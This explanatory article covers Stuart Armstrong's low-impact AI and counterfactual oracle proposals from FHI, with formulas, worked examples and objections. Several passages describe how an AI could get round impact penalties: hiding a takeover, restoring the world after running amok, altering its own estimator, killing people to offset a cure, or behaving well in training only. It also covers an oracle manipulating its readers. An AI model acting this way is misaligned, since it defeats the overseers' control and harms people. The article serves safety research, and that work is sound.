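# Low-impact AI and counterfactual oracles, two proposals from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

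## What problem were the two proposals meant to solve?

Low-impact AI and the counterfactual oracle are two designs meant to keep a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safe without anyone first having to work out what people value and teach it to the machine. Stuart Armstrong developed both while at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, with Benjamin Levinstein as co-author on the first and Xavier O'Rorke on the second. The papers date from 2015 to 2018. A low-impact AI has an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and a penalty for changing the world. A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, and it earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

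### How a simple goal becomes dangerous

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from three requests to an AI: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure a particular person's cancer. A weak AI would probably carry these out much as its owners intended, by improving a production line, sorting incoming messages, or looking for compounds that attack the cancer cells.

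A far more powerful AI could meet the same goals in other ways. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all the cells in her body. The paperclip case is worse, because a naive version of that goal requires extreme measures. An AI that seized the Earth's resources and sent colonisation projects to other planets would end up with more paperclips than one that ran a good factory. An AI could do these things without being hostile, because the goals leave out nearly everything that people care about.

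A designer could try to add the missing parts, first "and don't kill anyone", then "or inadvertently cause their deaths". But as the AI's power grows, it can affect more things, so the list has to grow too: no imprisoning people, no loss of happiness, no loss of free will or even of the feeling of it. Similarly, a cleaning robot may knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that a complex environment contains so many kinds of "vases" that programmers are unlikely to manage a penalty for every one. This is a practical argument, not a proof that no list could be complete. It has force because a gap in the list matters more the more capable the AI is.

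When Armstrong and Levinstein wrote, researchers already had two approaches to making advanced AI safe. In his "Friendly AI" approach, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, aimed to specify the safety conditions in as much detail as possible. Other researchers hoped that an AI could learn them from human feedback. Both approaches require giving the AI human values. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed one general restriction, that the AI leave the world roughly as it would have been without it. Such an AI would make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells, and then stop. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopaedia entry on the idea, illustrates it with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron. A low-impact agent would have an incentive to fill the cauldron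 while changing as little else as possible.

The oracle design takes a similar approach to an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI can do harm through its answers if its reward depends on how people react to them, so Armstrong and O'Rorke made the reward independent of anyone's reaction.

Both designs restrict what the AI has reason to do, and both depend on designers being able to choose what the AI cares about. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the second design, a reader asked him whether he was simply assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can construct one that cares only about the present question, or train it that way if it needs training. This answers the objection for an AI whose designers write down its goal, but for an AI that picks up its goals in training,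 the reply holds only if the training has the intended result.

### Terms from decision theory and machine learning

A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A reward is a number that an agent receives after an action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time.

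Reinforcement learning is usually modeled mathematically as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Most versions also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

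The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts well from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Suppose an agent is two moves from a goal square in a gridworld, a small grid of squares that researchers use as a test environment. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A step towards the goal has a Q-value of 0.9. A step away has a Q-value of about 0.73, since the agent then needs three more moves to arrive. One well-known suite of gridworlds, the AI Safety Gridworlds, includes a task in which the agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot reverse.

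In AI safety, boxing means confining an AI to an environment with little or no connection to the outside world. An oracle is an AI that can act in the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Armstrong published many of his ideas, credits the name to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Oxford, Berkeley and the 2012 oracle paper

Research on the dangers of advanced AI became more formal in the 2000s. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, researchers moved from speculation about the future towards decision theory, and modelled AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The history identifies Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two prominent figures of that period. Yudkowsky founded the California institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),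 and Bostrom founded FHI, which closed in 2024. Armstrong's two proposals also model AI as a maximiser. Both start from what such an agent would do under a given goal, and then change the goal.

The title page of the low-impact manuscript lists Armstrong at both FHI and MIRI, and Levinstein at FHI, which was then part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. O'Rorke, whose surname also appears as O'Rourke, co-authored the oracle paper.

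The earlier work on oracles came from within FHI. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, examines whether people could safely build and use an AI that only answers questions. Such an oracle is appealing because it starts without most of an AI's powers. The article covers physical confinement, the risk that the oracle might talk its keepers into something, the choice of safe questions, and ways to check the accuracy of the answers. It also discusses utility indifference, a way of arranging an AI's goals so that it has no preference about whether a chosen event happens. The acknowledgements include Yudkowsky and the researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, so Oxford and the Californian group were already in close contact.

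*Thinking inside the box* acknowledges in its abstract that even "this narrow approach presents considerable challenges". An oracle that cannot act directly on the world can still influence the people who read its answers. When Armstrong announced the later paper, he wrote that most oracle designs give the AI a motive to manipulate people through the contents of its answers, and that a highly intelligent oracle might be very good at it. Confinement does not remove that motive, because the answers have to leave the box for the oracle to be useful.

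### The "reduced impact" posts

Low-impact AI began in early 2012, when Armstrong published *The mathematics of reduced impact* on LessWrong as a request for help, with thanks to the researcher Paul Christiano. He observed that if a very powerful AI wants to cover the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future, far more important than who wins the next American presidential election. A safe AI's goal should be a minor fact, and the world should look much the same with the AI as without it. Armstrong wanted to turn this into a number that designers could build into the AI's motivation. He presented reduced impact as a way to give people time to correct errors, improve security and perhaps build a better AI with the first one's help, rather than as a final solution.

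In his 2012 post on impact, Armstrong used what he called a variant of his favourite device to define what the world would be like without the AI. One AI writes the source code for another, and the code travels down a wire on which a random event has a small chance of erasing it. Asking what would happen if the second AI had never existed then becomes asking what would happen if the code had been erased, which is an ordinary chance event. The low-impact paper also includes a random event on a wire, and the counterfactual oracle similarly depends on a rare random erasure of its answer, though the 2012 post does not propose that kind of oracle.

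Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a large penalty for changing the world would lead to an AI that exerts a great deal of power. Because small disturbances grow, an AI that wanted the world to stay on its expected course might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the effects of its own existence. In a comic example from the thread, an oracle correctly answers a question about a computer program, the reader sneezes at the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle then breaks out and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

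The first of two replies was that the AI can always do nothing. If success at its task is worth at most 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1, so the designers need only a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for a nanotechnology campaign. This assumes that doing nothing has a low penalty, and Yudkowsky answered that even the electrical activity in the AI's circuits would have spreading effects. The second reply, which answers that point better, was that the penalty compares probabilities as the AI estimates them. An AI that cannot predict which sneeze leads to which hurricane will give hurricanes the same probability either way. Armstrong and Levinstein later made this probabilistic argument too. It works only as long as the AI cannot trace the consequences of small events, and a more intelligent AI can trace more of them.

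Armstrong tried out a concrete case in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a post of February 2013 whose title borrows Bostrom's word for the idea, "domesticity". The AI's score is now a goal minus a penalty. The goal is to build at least one paperclip inside a sealed box, and after an hour an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. Halfway through, a random process decides whether a second AI, which will do the building, gets its code at all. The first AI, which writes the code, has three broad options:

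- It can write code that does nothing, which earns no reward and no penalty.
- It can write code that builds a paperclip or two, for nearly full reward and almost no penalty.
- It can write code that takes over the universe, for a slightly surer reward and, Armstrong hoped, a very large penalty.

The AI chooses the second option if it cannot foresee how events in the box affect the world after the explosion. If it is cleverer than its designers thought, it can foresee more consequences, which raises the penalty and makes doing nothing more attractive. Armstrong regarded this as a great security feature.

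One commenter objected that the AI might build the paperclip and then take over the universe so carefully that nobody found out and the future looked undisturbed. Armstrong answered that the penalty depends on what the AI itself expects, so it could not plan a takeover without registering the difference. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought a well-hidden takeover might still incur only a small penalty. Armstrong also conceded a more basic limitation, that the bomb destroys the paperclip along with everything else. He next considered how to get useful work out of such an AI, in *Reduced impact AI* in November 2013, with a story about a comet and a giant laser on the moon, and again in *High impact from low impact* in April 2015.

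### From manuscripts to published papers

Other researchers came to the problem through everyday machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, made "avoiding negative side effects" one of five research problems for present and future systems. Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked in 2012, was a co-author. Their suggestions included training an AI on many tasks so that it learns a general penalty for impact, since side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. They also suggested penalising an agent for getting into positions from which it could easily cause side effects. They pointed out that people have no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes, which is a problem for any penalty on change itself.

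MIRI's researchers had a similar aim, which Taylor et al. (2016) described as codifying the instruction to "find a way to cure Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic". They warned that naive attempts to formalise such goals usually reward behaviour that nobody intended.

The low-impact manuscript is dated 2015 but appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2017. Armstrong's short forum post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, also from May 2017, links to it as a write-up of "the various ideas we've had". Later authors tend to use the arXiv date. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), for instance, lists the manuscript as a work of 2017. Readers who rely on that date would place it after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the manuscript is older.

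The oracle paper changed more on its way to publication. A draft with three designs circulated in July 2016, and the paper reached arXiv in November 2017. By June 2018, a revised version presented two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle. The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its users already believe to be safe.

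## How does the low-impact proposal measure an AI's impact?

Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of a low-impact AI as a single formula:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's ordinary goal and R is the impact penalty, which grows as the AI changes the world more. The scaling factor μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how heavily impact counts against success at the task. The AI chooses whatever it expects to give the highest U. Such an AI has a simple task and a reason to leave everything else alone, so its purpose is easy to understand, but R is much harder to define.

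### Why the goal has a limit and the penalty has none

Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have a maximum, and they want the AI to be able to get close to it without much difficulty. If every paperclip added 1 to u without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty for taking over the Earth. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, for example, the AI gets credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any more. If ordinary work in a factory scores 0.99 out of a possible 1, seizing every other factory can add at most 0.01, so a small extra penalty is enough to outweigh the gain.

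The penalty R has no maximum in the general scheme, so more impact always increases it. If the penalty stopped rising at some level, an AI that had reached that level could do further damage without increasing it.

But an unlimited penalty can lead an AI to spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Arbital describes a penalty once proposed on a whiteboard that would have had this effect, because it was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. If an event has one chance in a billion and a penalty of a trillion, its expected penalty is 1,000, which far outweighs a goal worth at most 1. To avoid this, the penalty must grow more slowly than the probability shrinks.

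### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against an inaction baseline, the world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a definite probability, they adapt the wire from Armstrong's 2012 post so that an unstable gas has a tiny chance of blocking the AI's start signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks it. An AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

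The comparison uses conditional probabilities. P(A | X) is the probability of A if X happens, and it doesn't depend on how likely X is. So even if the gas blocked only one signal in a million, the designers would still have a baseline, and they would almost always have a working AI.

This baseline has a practical weakness. If the signal failed, the engineers would notice that nothing had happened, doubt their estimate of the wire's reliability and probably try again. The world given ¬X would then contain the same AI a little later, so the AI could do almost anything without making the two worlds differ. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this in a footnote and refer to other methods for making the AI disregard these repeat attempts.

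Arbital describes a related problem and credits it to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Each can reason that the result would be nearly the same without its own work, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, though their combined impact may be very large. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no other problems of this kind exist.

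They also put the AI in a sealed box, to hide it rather than confine it. If people could see the AI start, they would talk about it and act differently, and the two worlds would diverge before the AI had done anything. With the box closed, nobody outside can tell X from ¬X, so any visible difference has to come from the AI's decisions. *Reduced impact AI* makes the same point with a closed room in which the AI has enough tools to do whatever it wants. After an hour, the engineers overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously, so the AI has the option of leaving no trace.

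The box also helps to keep the penalty for doing nothing low, as the first reply to Yudkowsky's objection in 2012 assumed.

### Every action changes everything slightly

A world with the AI can never be exactly the same as a world without it. *The mathematics of reduced impact* illustrates this with a garden plant. If the plant had been a different species, it would have affected the particles around it differently, those would have affected others, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would have been in different positions. A useful definition of impact has to ignore such changes, which nobody cares about, and still count an AI leaving its box and taking over.

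Some small changes also grow into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election, but they argue it should not count as high impact, because many other trivial events could have changed the result of such a close election.

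The proposal takes the probabilistic approach from the 2012 discussion and counts only the changes the AI can predict in advance. Before the meal, the AI gives Alice a 50% chance whether or not it starts, so the difference is zero.

According to *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI should separately estimate the probability of an outcome with the AI present and with it absent before subtracting one from the other. Suppose the AI expects its existence to move a hurricane from one place to another but doesn't know which places. Any given town is then as likely to be hit with the AI present as with it absent, so the subtraction gives zero. If the AI instead estimated the size of the difference directly, it would know that a hurricane had moved somewhere, and the penalty would be large.

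### Sorting worlds into cells

Armstrong and Levinstein offer four ways of turning this idea into a number. In one, called "twenty billion questions", the designers choose an enormous number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on all of these facts. This is coarse-graining, because it ignores all other differences between the worlds.

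Coarse-graining makes the comparison possible by grouping worlds into cells. A fully described world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so it always has probability zero under X or under ¬X, but a cell can contain worlds of both kinds. The designers must leave out facts that reveal whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use. They can include a whole county's electricity use if normal variation hides the AI's share.

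The AI only estimates the variables, so nobody has to measure them. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, the stock exchange figures could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the signal would still determine which cell that world belongs to.

If V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

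R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The following example uses invented numbers and two variables: whether Shanghai shares rise or fall, and whether air pressure in Dhaka is above or below average. Their possible combinations form four cells.

| Cell | AI never starts | AI makes a few paperclips | AI seizes factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares rise, pressure high | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.025 |
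| Shares rise, pressure low | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.025 |
| Shares fall, pressure high | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.475 |
| Shares fall, pressure low | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.475 |
| Largest change (R) | | 0.001 | 0.225 |

Suppose μ is 10, the modest plan scores 0.99 on the task, and seizing factories scores the full 1. The modest plan's total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The seizure's total is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which is worse than the zero the AI gets for doing nothing. If μ were 0.01, however, the seizure would have the higher total, about 0.998 compared with 0.990 for the modest plan.

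A very powerful AI could in principle take control of the world and then set every variable to its expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, but say the variables are meant to keep the AI from starting such sweeping changes. They expect each new variable to make evasion harder, since the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

### Testing the largest-change formula

The calculations in this part are not from the paper. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 possible combinations of values, or cells. In this example, one variable is whether the Shanghai stock exchange is open, and the other nine are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Without the AI, the exchange is certain to be open, so the probability is spread evenly over the 512 "open" cells, with 1/512 in each. The AI is certain to close the exchange and does not affect the other nine variables, so with the AI the probability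 is spread evenly over the 512 "closed" cells.

The two distributions do not overlap, so every cell that was possible is now impossible, and vice versa. But no cell's probability has changed by more than 1/512, or about 0.002. With μ at 10, the penalty is only about 0.02.

More variables make this worse. With twenty, the largest change falls to about 0.000002, because the same probability is spread over more cells. The formula still gives a high penalty to an AI that forces the world into one particular cell, but an AI that leaves most variables to chance can make a drastic change with little penalty. The penalty also can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities, so it isn't unlimited as the general scheme requires. The choice of μ has to make up for that.

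Armstrong and Levinstein say the formula "could work" and mention softer versions, so its fault does not rule out coarse-graining itself. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had proposed adding up the changes over all the cells. In the stock exchange example, that sum is 2, the highest possible value.

The sum also fails when the number of variables is very large. Suppose there are a billion independent variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and the AI predictably nudges each to 50.1%. The expected number of "yes" answers rises from 500 million to 501 million, while the standard deviation, the typical variation by chance, is only about 16,000. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the sum is again close to 2, and the penalty for a billion trivial nudges would be as large as for a catastrophe.

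Checking each variable separately would handle both examples, giving 1 for closing the exchange and 0.001 for the nudges. It also fits the paper's description of many constraints that the AI must meet together. But it would miss an AI that changed how variables relate to each other, for example by making two of them always agree while each stayed at 50%.

Another objection, from a commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, is that comparing probability distributions can make a small chance of a huge impact look like a low impact. A plan with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise no effect, can't change the probability of any cell by more than 0.01. The formula measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how bad the new outcomes are.

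### How much it matters that the AI is on

Another measure does take account of what is at stake. If an AI has a high impact, then learning that it started is important news about the future. If it has a low impact, the news matters no more than many other facts. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to test this with a large set of utility functions, 𝒰, and a large set of facts, ℱ, that are compatible with both X and ¬X:

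R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E(u′ | S, X) is the expected value of the utility function u′ if the facts in S are true and the AI starts (X). The penalty is the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the expected value of any utility function in the set, for any selection of facts S. If one utility function counts the people alive, and there are eight billion, a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone lowers that function's expected value by 80 million.

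The facts in S are needed because effects can cancel on average. Suppose an AI's plan would make people richer if fuel prices rise and equally poorer if they fall. If both are equally likely, the expected effect is zero, but the measure detects the effects once S includes the price of fuel.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a class of utility functions that probably contains whatever people really care about. The designers would then add others to cover unforeseen weaknesses, and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI starts. They don't have to know which function is the right one. But the formula doesn't fix the scale of each function. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but it makes the penalty 1,000 times larger. Attainable utility preservation, a later method, also uses a set of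 other goals.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* proposes an alternative measure that compares the importance of different facts. In a normal year, the name of the next American president matters more than the possibility that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind, but this order reverses if a superintelligent AI is trying to take over. A low-impact AI should leave the ranking unchanged. The post calls this approach potentially very powerful but gives no finished formula for measuring importance.

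Low impact was attractive because it was independent of human values, and using a set of utility functions also reduces that independence. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of value judgements. She credited the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah, and mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which one has to know something about people's preferences. Choosing the variables for coarse-graining involves similar judgements. Still, it is easier to list things that might matter than to give a full account of what is good.

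### Whether anyone could tell afterwards

Armstrong and Levinstein propose measuring an AI's impact by whether an ideal reasoner, examining the world perhaps 50 years later, could tell if the AI had ever started. They build on the idea that a person who lived in nineteenth-century London probably had very little impact if no record of them remains.

No such reasoner has to exist. The AI has a realistic probability estimator, P′, and uses it to guess what an idealised version, P, with unlimited time and computing power, would conclude. If g is what the future turns out to contain and b is background information from before the start signal, the simplest version of the penalty is

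R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

where E′ is the AI's own expectation. The designers want this to be zero. But a perfect reasoner with access to everything might always find some trace, however carefully the AI behaved.

The solution is to give the reasoner the data a little at a time. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) credits the idea to conversations with Yudkowsky during a visit to FHI. He compared a paperclip-making AI with a harmless program that computes the digits of the number e in a similar shielded room. If the AI filled the universe with paperclips, a superintelligence sampling random data 50 years later would detect the AI almost at once but take far longer to detect the program. The AI has low impact if both take the same amount of evidence to detect. Armstrong saw an obvious way for the AI to cheat. It could find out whether the other program ran and spread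 the news across the universe, making both equally easy to detect.

The 2015 formula does without the second program. Let ρ be the proportion of the future data that the reasoner has sampled, and g(ρ) the sample itself:

R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g(ρ) | X, b) / P(g(ρ) | ¬X, b)] > 10, or the reverse ratio passes 10

A ratio of 10 means the sample is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The choice of 10 is arbitrary.

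As printed, this formula is backwards. An AI that is harder to detect requires a larger sample, which means a larger R and a larger penalty. Suppose again that μ is 10. An AI that takes over the world might show up in a billionth of the data, so its penalty would be almost zero. An AI that worked quietly and showed up only after 99.9% of the data would have a penalty of 9.99. The sign has to be reversed, for example by using 1 − R as the penalty. The penalty is then almost 10 for the takeover and 0.01 for the quiet work. The 2014 post makes the intended direction clear, and *Reduced impact AI* subtracts a likelihood ratio that grows as the evidence for the AI grows, so this seems to be an error in presentation.

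A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. The reply was that the AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of those years and populate the world with people who had false memories. It would also have to overtake the light that had already left the solar system. Examining a longer stretch of the future, or distant regions more precisely than nearby ones, would make the deception harder.

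### Comparing the two futures as wholes

For the last measure, designers could compare the shapes of two probability distributions over possible futures, using their averages, spread and peaks, without matching particular outcomes. If the AI is weak or absent, the future could go in many directions, so the distribution is wide. A powerful AI pursuing a goal would make the future much more predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that this leaves people with little understanding of what they are comparing. An AI might produce a distribution with the right shape in a world it had reshaped entirely to suit its goal.

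They also considered measuring the distance between the distributions. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

If P gives some outcome a positive probability and Q gives it zero, the ratio is infinite and so is the total. That always happens here, because the event that the gas blocks the signal has probability 1 given ¬X and 0 given X. The divergence of the ¬X distribution from the X distribution is therefore infinite for every AI, harmless or destructive, and can't be used to choose between them. Coarse-graining would avoid the problem as long as every cell were possible under both X and ¬X, but abstract comparison is meant to work without cells.

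Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using bounded measures called Bregman divergences, but leave open whether any would work. One of these adds up the squared differences in probability. Since no world is possible under both X and ¬X, the total is the sum of the squared probabilities under X plus the same sum under ¬X. An AI that leaves the future evenly spread over 1,000 worlds adds 0.001, and one that narrows it to ten adds 0.1. This calculation, which again is not from the paper, fits the idea that a powerful AI narrows the future. It also confirms the weakness of the approach, because a disaster that could unfold in 1,000 equally likely ways would add only 0.001.

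### Arbital's objections to defining impact

According to the Arbital entry on low impact, probably no one yet knows how to define it. The obvious attempt is to penalize the AI for each variable it affects, so that it affects as few as possible. This fails because every event affects every later event. Twitching a thumb, for example, eventually exerts a minute gravitational force on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If any effect counts, all actions affect the same enormous number of variables and receive the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which action the AI chooses.

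An AI with this flaw could also pass its tests. During training it might have a simple model of the world, in which most actions affect only a few things, and it would appear to choose the least disruptive actions. Later it might learn enough physics to realise that everything affects everything. The penalty would then stop working, possibly when the AI was already too intelligent for people to shut down.

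Arbital next considers measuring how far the AI's actions move things from where they would have been if it had done nothing. Chaos is a problem for this measure because, if any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere within a year, the AI might as well rearrange it to suit its goal, or cause a hurricane on purpose.

These objections mostly don't apply to the four measures, because the measures count only predictable changes. Twitching a thumb doesn't change the probability of a hurricane in Florida, while a plan to cause one might raise that probability from 1% to 95%.

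According to Arbital, this answer is worrying because it confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of the world. The answer raises the question of whether an AI may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Under the paper's measures, that depends on which variables are used. An AI that can't name the victims can still predict that more people will fall ill, and a variable for hospital admissions would reflect the difference. The objection is stronger when the AI doesn't foresee the harm, because none of the four measures penalises an honest mistake.

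The AI also calculates the penalty itself, with its own estimator. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known issue and ask what would happen if the AI modified the estimator. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact ought to make sure its later versions have low impact too. If the designers defined the estimator loosely, as the output of a certain machine, the AI could alter that machine.

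Counting only predictable changes doesn't help with another of Arbital's cases, in which an AI told to cure cancer with minimal impact cures it, then kills enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths at what it would have been otherwise. The AI can predict both effects. Any measure that includes the death rate counts the drop caused by the cure as impact, and the killings reverse that drop. Other variables might reflect the killings, but the AI would still have a reason to cancel the result its owners wanted.

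## How could a low-impact AI do anything useful?

Penalizing every predictable change also penalizes the changes that the AI's owners want. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that low impact may often be incompatible with any progress on the task. If an AI visibly does something, people will report and discuss it, and the discussion could affect AI research, economic policy or philosophy. An AI that can predict such effects has to count them as impact, even if its work was harmless.

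Designers want an AI with low negative impact, but they can't define the negative impacts in advance. They usually have a much clearer idea of the result they want, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit that result while still penalizing all other impacts.

### Why not just lower the penalty?

The most obvious method is to adjust μ, the number that sets how heavily impact counts against success. Designers could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had written that once the goal has a limit, everything depends on how the goal is weighted against the penalty.

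Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. Designers don't know the right value of μ, so they don't know how quickly to approach it. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip past the safe settings to a dangerous one.

The size of the safe range depends on the AI's options. In the earlier factory example, the modest plan scores 0.99 with an impact of 0.001, and seizing factories scores 1 with an impact of 0.225. The modest plan beats doing nothing when μ is below 990, and it beats seizing factories when μ is above about 0.045. Designers who halved μ at each step would try about 14 values in this range before leaving it.

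Now suppose the task is harder, so that careful work scores only 0.5, and news of it spreads so widely that its impact is 0.2. With these invented numbers, the totals are:

| Value of μ | Do nothing | Careful work | Seize factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.550 |

The AI goes directly from doing nothing to seizing factories. Lowering μ in smaller steps wouldn't help, because careful work is not the best option at any value of μ. Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the AI can easily get close to the maximum score makes this jump less likely. But if news of any success had as much impact as a seizure, no value of μ would get the AI to do even an easy task safely.

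### Leaving the message out of the penalty

Another option is to let the AI send a message, O, and exclude the contents of O from the penalty. A second system sends a random message if the AI never starts, so that every message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The coarse-graining penalty then becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means that the AI starts, and V_w is the list of the chosen variables' values in world w. The formula compares two worlds in which people receive the same message, from the AI in one and by chance in the other.

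Suppose the message describes a new drug. People who received that description by chance would test and sell the drug too, so the drug exists in both worlds and adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, only the AI's world would contain the copies, and the penalty would rise.

This lets the message have any amount of influence while still blocking every other way the AI could affect the world. But it doesn't make the message safe. The penalty would be no higher if the drug were a poison, or if the message persuaded someone to build a more dangerous machine. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore call this an unsafe output channel. In *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong wrote that such a special channel "feels like cheating".

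### Conditioning on a later success

Armstrong and Levinstein next try to limit what the message can do. They replace the random system with one that sends sensible messages, such as a person, a chatbot or a whole brain emulation (a software copy of a human brain). A sensible message is then no longer evidence that the AI started. However, the AI now has a reason to imitate that system perfectly and do nothing more, which is no use to its owners.

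The proposed solution is an announcement, A, that the AI's owners make later if things go well. For example, owners who want advice on shares might announce that the AI's advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty uses A in place of O, so it compares only worlds in which the owners make the announcement.

In a more precise version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI never starts, a random process picks one instead. A is the announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others, so P(A | ¬X) is 1/1000.

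Suppose the AI's choice would win 30% of the time. The ordinary penalty could count the increase from 0.1% to 30% as impact. The new penalty doesn't, because it compares a world where the AI's stock won with one where a random stock won by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump", since it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway.

The penalty still applies to how the AI gets its result. If the AI rigged the stock exchange, the world would differ from one in which a random pick won honestly. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, because the announcement is only loosely connected with what the owners want. An AI with that goal could trick or force them into announcing a success. In a world without the AI, the announcement is a reliable sign that things went well, and the penalty keeps the world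 with the AI close to that one.

This method works best for choosing among options that people already have. Armstrong and Levinstein want success to have a reasonable chance without the AI, so that the world they use for comparison is fairly normal. If A announced that a fortune had grown a thousandfold overnight, fraud or a bank error would be a more likely explanation than good advice in a world without the AI. An AI that made its own world resemble that one might not be safe.

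The penalty also covers only worlds where the owners make the announcement. In the stock example, that leaves out the 70% of cases where the AI's choice loses, so an AI that planned to do harm only after a losing choice would incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss this gap, but designers could probably close it with a second penalty that compares the worlds without an announcement.

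### Two AIs and an asteroid

In *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong proposed using two AIs to get a large effect without a special output channel. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a correctly aimed laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the planet is a large impact.

The paper calls the two AIs Alice and Bob. Alice has to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob has to give the y-coordinate. The designers make each AI care only about worlds where the other is off. In the worlds Alice cares about, nobody supplies the right y-coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore has a low impact, and Alice gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both AIs are almost certain to be on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

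Alice can correctly believe that Bob is almost certainly on and still ignore that possibility in its decisions, much as a counterfactual oracle ignores the worlds in which people read its answer. Alice also has no reason to escape or to hide something harmful in its coordinate if doing so would have a large impact with Bob off.

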